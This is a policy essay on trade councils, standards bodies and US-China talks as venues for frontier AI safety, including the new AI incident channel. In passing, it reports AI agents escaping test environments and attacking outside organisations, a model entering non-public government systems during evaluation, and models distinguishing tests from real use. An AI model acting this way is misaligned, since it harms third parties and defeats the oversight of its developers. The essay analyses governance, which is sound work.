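# Trade and Standards Forums as Venues for Frontier AI Safety

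## What trade and standards forums do, and how to judge them on AI safety

Trade and standards forums are the councils, treaties, licensing systems and committees through which governments and companies settle the terms on which goods, services and technology cross borders. Most of their work concerns ordinary products. They decide, for example, what counts as a safe toy and which laboratories may test it. The first trade agreement to mention artificial intelligence, between China and Mauritius, dates from 2019, according to Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, trade specialists at the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, in *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*. Governments have handled most AI safety work elsewhere, at dedicated summits and through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Some trade lawyers and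 economists think it is a mistake to leave trade forums out.

### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of model size or computing power. A rule with a fixed threshold that covers the right models this year may no longer do so next year.

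One group of harms comes from misuse. AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-linked groups already use such tools. Models can also give laboratory instructions relevant to biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. It is unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still stops novices.

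Loss of control is a separate risk, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI's models breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The agents did not escape permanently, but they left the test environments without being told to.

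The remaining harm is theft. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's permission. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2024 that if capabilities kept rising fast, adequate protection would take far more investment than developers were on course to make. Developers cannot recall stolen weights, just as they cannot recall published ones, and in both cases users can strip out the safeguards more easily than if the weights had stayed private. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, in its summary of the 2026 safety report, highlights the warning that theft or leakage could give outsiders access even to closed models.

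A safety commitment is a stated duty of a government or company to test, secure, limit, report on or oversee frontier AI. Such commitments are common, but checks on them are scarce. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, though most such efforts remain voluntary. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were fairly well supplied with institutions but weaker on evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

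### Five kinds of venue

A trade council is a standing body in which governments settle trade and technology questions by negotiation. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council is the main one to have taken up AI. Officials divide the work among groups and publish joint statements, which no court enforces. Such talks can also set up an incident channel, an agreed way for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

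Trade agreements are treaties, and many include a procedure for settling disputes. They cut tariffs and also limit the rules that governments make at home. The World Trade Organization (WTO) calls a product rule, standard or test procedure that can hinder imports a technical barrier to trade, and a WTO agreement of that name sets limits on such measures. Governments may still protect safety, but they may have to justify how they do it.

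Standards bodies are committees of experts, many from industry, who write technical standards. These are published specifications or procedures that are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The main international venue for AI standards is the joint work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Mutual recognition agreements build on such work by having one jurisdiction accept tests or certificates from another, so exporters don't have to repeat them.

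Export controls restrict trade, whereas the other four venues mostly open markets subject to conditions. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain places or users. For AI, the important listed goods are advanced chips.

### One toy, from the rulebook to the border

A factory in Asia that wants to sell a battery-powered toy car in the European Union must meet requirements that EU legislators have set in general terms. The car must not endanger a child through, for example, its mechanical parts, chemicals, wiring or flammability. According to the European Commission's *Toy safety* page, the European standards organisations supply the technical detail. Their committees turn "must not catch fire easily" into something a laboratory can measure.

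Once the Commission has requested such a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a toy made to it meets the legal requirements it covers. Article 15 of the EU's 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, which Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport* reproduces, limits this presumption of conformity to those requirements. If a committee has left a hazard out of the standard, following the standard does not show that the toy is safe from that hazard.

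Then somebody has to show that this particular car complies, through testing, inspection, audit or certification. This step is called conformity assessment. The EU lets toymakers either check a toy themselves against the harmonised standards or send it to a notified body, an independent examiner that an EU country has designated. Either way, the toy then carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance, though many shoppers take it for a government seal.

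In the United States, a manufacturer's own checks are not enough for children's products. Every such product must be tested by an outside laboratory that the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), has accepted, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*. The manufacturer or importer must then certify that the product meets the CPSC's rules, and since July 2026 importers of most regulated consumer products have had to file their certificates electronically with customs. A company selling the same toy car in the United States and Europe therefore needs two sets of proof, unless the governments have agreed on mutual recognition, in which case it needs only one.

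European customs officers carried out 387,588 inspections on nearly six billion imported items in 2025. That is 65 inspections per million items, down from 203 in 2022, according to Commission figures reported in the *EU customs* article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) describes a targeted operation in which officers checked 20,000 toys and small electronic goods sent directly by sellers outside the EU. More than half broke EU product standards, and of those sent to a laboratory, 84 per cent proved dangerous. The laboratories tested only a selection, so the 84 per cent figure doesn't apply to toys in general. Still, a strict law, a detailed standard and a mark on the box had done little about sellers whom nobody inspected. From August 2030, every toy will need a digital product passport that border officers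 can scan.

Frontier AI would strain this scheme at the laboratory stage, before it reached the border. A toy car burns the same way in a laboratory as in a home, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that pre-release results do not reliably predict risk after release.

### The claim, and the presumption against it

The claim to be tested is that these venues deserve more of the attention that summits and safety institutes get. One argument for it is that customs services, accredited laboratories, standards committees and dispute panels already have staff, budgets and leverage. Leverage here means whatever a venue can withhold or impose when somebody breaks a commitment, such as market access, chips, a certificate or money. The other argument is that a government can skip a safety summit with almost no consequences, but can't so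 easily ignore the conditions for selling into its largest export market or the licence its companies need to get advanced chips.

The fullest version is in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* by Meltzer (2023), a trade specialist at the Brookings Institution. He proposes that AI forums and standards bodies write the content and trade negotiators put it into trade agreements. Governments could, for example, write the G7's code of conduct for AI into their trade deals, promise to base domestic AI rules on international standards, and negotiate mutual recognition of AI audits.

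Kushe and Mugdha (2025) go further in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, calling these agreements "the only viable mechanism" for harmonising AI regulation for now. They point out that no global body can enforce AI rules or settle disputes about them, and that a single WTO member can block a group of others from going ahead. They would also have trade agreements require the parties to notify each other of AI safety incidents. "Only" is too strong, since domestic law such as the EU's AI Act already binds foreign developers who sell in Europe, but they are right that there is no global enforcer.

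The opposing presumption is that trade institutions exist to move goods and put safety second when the two conflict. The vocabulary of trade law supports this view, since it describes safety rules as possible barriers. Even toy safety rules have a trade aim, and the Council of the EU's *Toy safety* page pairs the protection of children with the free movement of toys.

AI gives more specific grounds for worry. Meltzer finds that existing agreements include commitments to allow free flows of data across borders and not to demand source code as a condition of market access. Both commitments have exceptions for legitimate public goals. Even so, an inspector who wants to look inside a model is asking for something close to what the source-code clause forbids, and Kushe and Mugdha note that such clauses do not mention model weights or safety documents. By October 2025 only about 2 per cent of regional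 trade and digital economy agreements had any explicit AI provision, and most of those provisions were promises to try. Sutthivana and colleagues, who favour the idea, concede that the existing provisions are limited in scope and enforceability.

Commercial motives can lead to stricter safety rules. The wish for a single market gave EU governments a reason to agree on toy safety, and they tightened the chemical limits in 2009 and again in 2025. But the toy example doesn't show how the same institutions would behave if a safety rule held back a few very valuable companies whose home governments badly want them to win.

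### Five tests

Settling that requires looking at what each venue does with an actual safety commitment. The same five questions apply to trade venues, summits and safety institutes.

1. Whom does the commitment bind? A treaty binds governments, and it reaches a developer only if some government passes a law or attaches a condition to a sale. EU toy rules bind every seller who wants European customers, wherever the factory stands.
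2. What exactly does it require? A laboratory can measure a limit on flammability. Nobody can measure a promise to cooperate on trustworthy AI. Of nine Asia-Pacific trade agreements with provisions specifically on AI, six do not name the governance framework that the parties should follow, as Sutthivana and colleagues found.
3. Who checks? It may be the developer itself, an outside auditor in the developer's pay, or an authority with the power to demand access. For frontier AI the checker also needs a test that works.
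4. What does a breach cost? The penalty counts only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. If European customs officers picked parcels at random, a €10,000 fine for an unsafe toy would cost the sender an expected 65 cents a parcel.
5. Does the commitment survive a change of government? The EU has had toy safety legislation since 1988, through two replacements and a great many elections. A joint statement lasts as long as both sides keep turning up.

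A high mark on one test does not make up for a zero on another, since people can break a precise duty without consequence if nobody checks it. The toy regime does well on scope, precision and durability but badly on detection, especially for small sellers. An established toy company has shops, a brand and assets that a regulator can reach, while the anonymous seller of a single parcel has none of these and faces an inspection rate of one in 15,000. Today's frontier developers are much more like the established company, which supports the claim, but someone running a stolen copy of their weights is like the parcel seller.

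## The EU-US Trade and Technology Council

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council worked on AI for two and a half years, and its ministers last met in April 2024. The council produced a list of shared definitions, a plan that officials had only partly carried out, and a promise that two AI offices would keep talking.

US President Joe Biden, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, launched the Trade and Technology Council at a summit in June 2021, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Establish Common Principles to Update the Rules* (2021). Three members of Biden's cabinet and two of the Commission's executive vice-presidents chaired its ministerial meetings, and ten working groups of officials did the work between meetings. At the first meeting, in Pittsburgh, the ministers assigned AI to the group on technology standards and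 asked all ten groups for concrete results by the next meeting. Other groups handled export controls and investment screening, which let governments block exports and investments, but the ministers did not make any AI agreement conditional on either.

The council was designed without the power to make binding rules. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) describes the cooperation as "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side. The Commission sent its draft joint statements to the EU's member states for endorsement under a procedure for non-binding instruments. It sent one of these, the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), six days before ministers met in Washington.

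### From Pittsburgh to Leuven

In the AI annex to the Pittsburgh statement of 29 September 2021, the EU and US affirmed their "willingness and intention" to develop trustworthy AI and opposed social scoring systems that violate people's rights. They named four areas of cooperation: upholding the OECD's AI principles, discussing ways to measure qualities such as accuracy and bias, running joint research projects, and writing an economic study of AI and jobs. Only the study had a definite end product, which they published in December 2022.

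The Council of the European Union's *Trade and Technology Council WG1* (2021) reproduces an earlier, more specific draft of 15 September, in which the two sides agreed to build a common toolkit for measuring and evaluating biometric identification, including facial recognition. Two weeks later the toolkit was gone, and the ministers intended only to discuss measurement in general.

The council's main AI document is the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). It is dated 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials had drafted it before most governments were thinking about frontier AI. They planned three strands of work.

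- On terms, they would map how each side's laws and guidelines, and the international standards, used words such as "risk", "bias" and "robustness", and then agree on shared meanings. A regulator can make little use of a foreign test for robustness if the two countries mean different things by the word.
- On standards and tools, they would find the international standards that mattered to both sides and build a public online hub of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness.
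- On risks, they would keep a tracker of existing and emerging dangers, fed by data on real incidents, and develop tests that worked on both sides of the Atlantic.

The work on risks came closest to frontier safety. The roadmap notes that the emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems make evaluation difficult. But nearly all of it is worded as intention ("intend to", "expect to", "could"), and it sorts the tasks into short-term and long-term without dating any of them. It also specifies that the hub would not constrain either side's regulators.

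Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the roadmap in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, seeing in it a workable path from shared principles to practice. Some consumer advocates worried that the council would have too much influence. In *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), they argued that definitions should come from elected legislators. If officials settled the meaning of a word like "bias" before legislators had finished their own laws, a narrow transatlantic definition might leave out kinds of discrimination that the EU covers. This is a reasonable objection to giving such a council more power, and anyone who wants trade bodies to write AI safety rules has to answer it.

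Officials avoided that danger. At a public event on the roadmap in May 2023, they told participants that both sides retained full autonomy and that the council "will not produce standards", according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023). The same month, at their fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, ministers announced three expert groups, one for each strand. Setting up these groups was the roadmap's first short-term task and took about six months.

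By the sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, the work on terms had clearly produced results. In the joint statement that the White House published, ministers reported an updated list of key AI terms with mutually accepted definitions. The heads of the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute had also briefed each other on their work, and they now committed to a standing dialogue between scientists on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. Ministers encouraged developers of advanced AI to apply the G7's code of conduct, which Meltzer wants governments to write into trade deals. They did not mention the hub or the tracker in the passage on AI, sixteen months after promising both.

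The council did better on semiconductors. Under one arrangement, each government warned the other of likely disruptions in chip supply, and ministers said it had already proved useful for monitoring the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Under another, they told each other about subsidies. At Leuven they extended both arrangements for three years. The council could therefore run an early-warning system between governments, but its AI plans never got beyond a tracker of incidents.

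### Why there was no seventh meeting

The council was not based on a treaty, and its working groups took their tasks and deadlines from ministers, so a new American administration had no obligation to call another meeting. When Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, the three American chairs were about to leave office, and his administration chose to deal with the EU mainly through tariffs. The new dialogue between the EU and US AI offices was equally vulnerable, since the American institute was soon renamed and given a new mission.

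Policy had also changed. At Leuven, both sides had endorsed a "risk-based approach" to AI, and the roadmap assumed that each would keep regulating or guiding AI according to risk. Shared metrics are much less useful when one side no longer wants the other to regulate.

Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, draws on workshops he ran on the subject for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He writes that the turning point for European officials in the broader quarrel was the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026. That was more than a year after the election, too late to explain why the council stopped, but it helps explain why nobody has revived it. Scott thinks the two sides are moving closer on AI governance and other digital questions but distrust each other too much to admit it in public.

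### Chips for security rules

Trump and von der Leyen agreed a trade truce at Turnberry in Scotland in July 2025, and the two sides set out its terms the next month. Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reported that the EU "will match" American security requirements to get access to sensitive technologies. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) uses softer wording. The EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and "plans to work with" the United States on adopting technology security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States will "endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports once those requirements are in place.

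The reported pairing of chips and security rules is real, but the two sides did not list the requirements or set a deadline. "Security" here means keeping chips and know-how away from certain countries. None of the statement's 19 points deals with dangerous model capabilities, how developers test their models, or the EU's AI Act. The closest points are promises to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity, help standards organisations on both sides work together, and cooperate on export controls.

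The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *U.S., EU Announce Framework for Trade Agreement* that the framework is non-binding, as the council's statements were, but the EU passed legislation to carry it out anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the European Parliament approved the deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026, and SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) reports that the member states gave final approval the same month. Car tariffs probably explain much of the EU's willingness to act. The United States had promised to cut its tariffs on European cars from the first day of the month in which the EU introduced its bill, so European carmakers could see what each month of delay would cost.

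Promises without such a trigger fared worse. In *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026) concluded a year after Turnberry that many were proving hard to honour, and that the pledge to buy $750 billion of American energy had never been realistic. The security promise is still in dispute. On 30 November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded to a US bill that could hit ASML, the Dutch maker of chip factory equipment, by insisting that there was "no leakage" through European export controls (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026).

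### Pressure on European rules

In the August 2025 statement, both sides also committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining "unjustified". The only European concession they spelled out was that the EU would not impose network usage fees, which are charges on online services for the traffic they send. Gijs and colleagues describe a promise to ease technology regulations as part of the Turnberry bargain. According to Stan, it was still an open question in June 2026 whether the EU's two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, would survive American trade pressure.

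In the same statement, the EU made a vague promise to try to keep its supply-chain laws, which cover companies' environmental and social responsibilities, from posing "undue restrictions on transatlantic trade". CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reported that a year later, on 14 August 2026, the United States publicly cited this promise when it urged the EU to ease those laws. American negotiators could use the clause on digital barriers against the AI Act in the same way.

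There is less evidence that they have already done so successfully. The EU has postponed parts of the AI Act, but European companies had asked for that too, so it is hard to say how much of the delay is due to Washington. While the trade deal was in force, the Commission also kept questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that broke out of their test environments, as Stanciuc reported.

More open pressure has come through Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU's member states hesitated before letting the Commission join. Some feared that the United States might try to divide them, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. The Commission signed on 25 June, as it announced in *Commission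 signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). A day later, the State Department named nearly three dozen countries that had signed a separate declaration under the same initiative, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That declaration commits governments to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

In November the United States tried to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, risks to their regulatory autonomy and the draft's handling of the term "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). India, the United States and eight other countries signed the resulting declaration in San Francisco (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Well under half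 as many countries signed it as had joined the original declaration.

By late 2026, AI negotiations between the EU and the United States mostly concerned chips, supply chains and trade barriers, and the two had no regular ministerial forum for model safety. In June, after the US cut access to AI, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). She also called for cooperation on powerful new models, a request for which the council would have been the obvious venue.

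### The council on the five tests

The 2025 framework makes a useful comparison, because the same two parties negotiated it and it is also non-binding.

| Test | The council's AI work, 2021–2024 | The August 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Two administrations, politically; no developer | Two administrations, politically, until they legislate |
| What does it require? | Define terms, map standards, exchange information | Tariff cuts in detail; chip security in outline; nothing on model safety |
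| Who checks? | The same officials, at their next meeting | Each side watches the other |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing | Possibly higher tariffs or slower chip exports |
| Does it survive a change of government? | The ministerial meetings did not | Too early to tell, since Trump is still in office |

Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the council the premier platform for transatlantic coordination on AI and attributed its limited impact to its being non-binding. She was right that its impact was limited, but the framework suggests that legal form was not the main problem, since a non-binding text moved the European Parliament to act when tariffs depended on it. The council had nothing comparable to offer or withhold on AI, and a treaty version of its roadmap would still have obliged the parties mainly to hold workshops and compare definitions.

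Leverage also has drawbacks. Bosticco (2026) argues in *Why the United States Needs Europe in Order to Win the Technology Race* that Washington should offer its allies a stake in building new technology rather than exploit their dependence on it. A government that gives in to a tariff threat may do only the minimum while it looks for other suppliers.

The best defence of the council is that it was meant for coordination, not enforcement. Regulators who have met and agree on terms can react faster in a crisis and take a common position to the standards bodies, whose work sometimes becomes binding. The council also cost little, and by the Leuven meeting it had put the two most relevant AI offices in direct contact and officials had begun to coordinate in this way.

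But this defence depends on the contacts and vocabulary lasting, and their record is poor. The dialogue between the AI offices was seven months old when Americans voted. The shared definitions remain on paper, but they did not prevent a dispute over terms in November 2026, when the two sides had to describe the most powerful AI systems in a document that mattered to them. It is true that the council left nothing enforceable, but a more serious criticism is that so little of what it left is in use.

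The council is weak evidence for or against the wider claim about trade venues. The case for these venues depends on their leverage, but on AI the council worked much like a summit with better follow-up. The 2025 framework did have leverage, but neither government used it for AI safety.

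## US-China trade talks and the AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel, which the EU-US council never did in two and a half years of work on AI. The two countries are open rivals in AI, and their officials worked out the idea during a trade negotiation, so the agreement is the best support so far for the claim that trade venues can produce safety measures. Ten weeks later, neither government had published who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning.

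### How AI joined the trade agenda

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and trade officials did not lead it. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led for the US, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led for China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

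Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast Biden's term. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

Donald Trump's team at first had little interest in reviving talks with China on AI. Someone who urged them to do so during the transition described their view as "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They changed their minds in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos, alarmed officials in both capitals. Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had in many other areas.

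Accounts differ on what the Beijing summit achieved. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that the leaders discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, and that chip export controls did not come up. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI governance. Both can be right, since the only outcome on AI was an agreement to hold talks. The leaders also agreed in principle on a Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts.

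By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already running the trade negotiations, was leading the American side of the AI talks. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms such as what defines a frontier model, which is roughly what the EU-US council had spent its time on. On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming meeting as the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office, but the meeting ended up covering both AI and trade.

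### Five days in September

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a line of communication, well short of a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has pressed most consistently to reopen.

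Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up, but Chinese officials did not publicly respond to the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported before the talks that the Americans would also ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. The published results include no such arrangement.

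Xi came to Washington four days later. The White House published the outcome late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The two countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

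The White House and Chinese versions differ in small ways. The White House put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese put it "in November 2026". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms matters little for a dialogue but could matter more for an alert system, because someone must eventually decide which systems the duty to warn covers.

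Neither side defined an incident. Bessent's proposal on the Sunday limited incidents to matters of national security, but by Friday the public wording no longer included even that loose threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

The channel was one of many items in the talks. AP's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders extended their tariff truce by two months, agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and kept working on US complaints about supplies of rare earths, metals whose export China had restricted in response to US tariffs. China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The Board of Trade, which is meant to cut tariffs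 on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, began operating.

The Board of Trade is the closest thing the United States and China have to a trade council, but it has no role in AI. It handles only goods that neither government treats as strategic, such as farm products and holiday decorations. By contrast, the EU-US council had a working group on technology standards that also covered AI. The American and Chinese leaders set up their AI dialogue alongside the Board of Trade, and the two are connected through the senior officials who negotiated both.

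The White House limited the dialogue's ambitions from the start. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

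### November

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Bessent gave the fullest account of what the Americans wanted in a speech in New York on 10 November, the day the tariff truce would have expired without the extension. He expected officials to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Comparing testing methods would be the most substantial safety work in any of these talks. But this was an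 American expectation, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither testing nor human command.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel.

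The promised November dialogue probably did not take place as a separate meeting. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date, and by early December there was no public report that officials had met separately. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue, so the White House could say that the leaders' conversation kept the promise. However, two presidents would not compare testing methods in such a conversation.

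The channel's status is just as unclear. Bessent said in November that the two governments were still establishing it. Neither has named the office that would send or receive a warning, and nobody has reported an alert. A government might well keep an alert secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that neither side has used the channel.

### What a warning would involve

OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. It remains unsettled how the new US-China channel, had it been working, would have handled a similar incident at a Chinese service.

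OpenAI would first have to notice the intrusion and tell the American government. The agreement binds only the two governments, so Washington can pass on only what it learns from the developer or finds out for itself. An American official would then decide whether the event was serious enough to report. Under Bessent's original wording, a break-in at a statistics service with no loss of personal data might not count as a national security event, though Beijing could easily disagree.

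If Washington did send the warning, it would need to quickly reach whoever defends China's government networks. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe that an American model had broken in by accident, since Washington would say the same after a deliberate break-in. The obvious way to prove it was an accident is to hand over technical records of what the model did, but these could reveal how the model works and where the Chinese network is weak.

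Christopher LaRoche worries about this last stage in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. EconoTimes summarises his argument that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay even those.

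Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and LaRoche also draws on the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. Those contacts are a fair precedent for the idea that enemies can benefit from talking, but the leaders involved commanded the missiles, whereas private companies build and run most AI systems. Some developers also publish their model weights, so a criminal in a third country could carry out an attack with a Chinese model that no one in China controls. Bessent spoke of each government reporting serious incidents involving "its" models, but it is unclear whether that would include such an attack.

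### Human control of military decisions

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first statement is much broader and would cover a drone choosing a target during a battle, while the second might cover only the order to start fighting.

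Chinese accounts of the meeting do not confirm either version. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is consistent with both, but he was speaking about AI in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed at the end of November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it.

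The Lima statement of 2024 is narrower than the Shenzhen understanding because it covers only the use of nuclear weapons, but both presidents affirmed it. Lima remains the firmer commitment until Beijing describes the Shenzhen understanding in its own words.

### Did the trade agenda help?

The Geneva dialogue makes a rough comparison, since the same two countries discussed AI there without trade on the table.

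| | Geneva, 2024 | Treasury-led talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary, with the trade representative |
| Chinese lead | A foreign ministry department | A vice premier, with the trade negotiator |
| Other business | None | Tariffs, rare earths, farm goods |
| Result | Talks, then a nuclear statement in Lima later that year | A dialogue and an incident channel, both agreed on paper |
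| After a change of US government | It ended | Too early to tell |

The trade agenda seems to have helped because Bessent and He could take a proposal straight to their presidents, who had several meetings to prepare for. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Bessent's claim that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year. An alert system went from proposal to agreement in five days, whereas the EU-US council took about six months just to set up its expert groups. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability more durable.

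The trade talks were probably not the only cause of the AI incident channel. Mythos had frightened both governments in the spring, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of their test environments in the summer. Given that alarm, the two presidents might have agreed on a channel through their diplomats even without the trade talks. The talks helped because a senior Treasury official already had a meeting scheduled.

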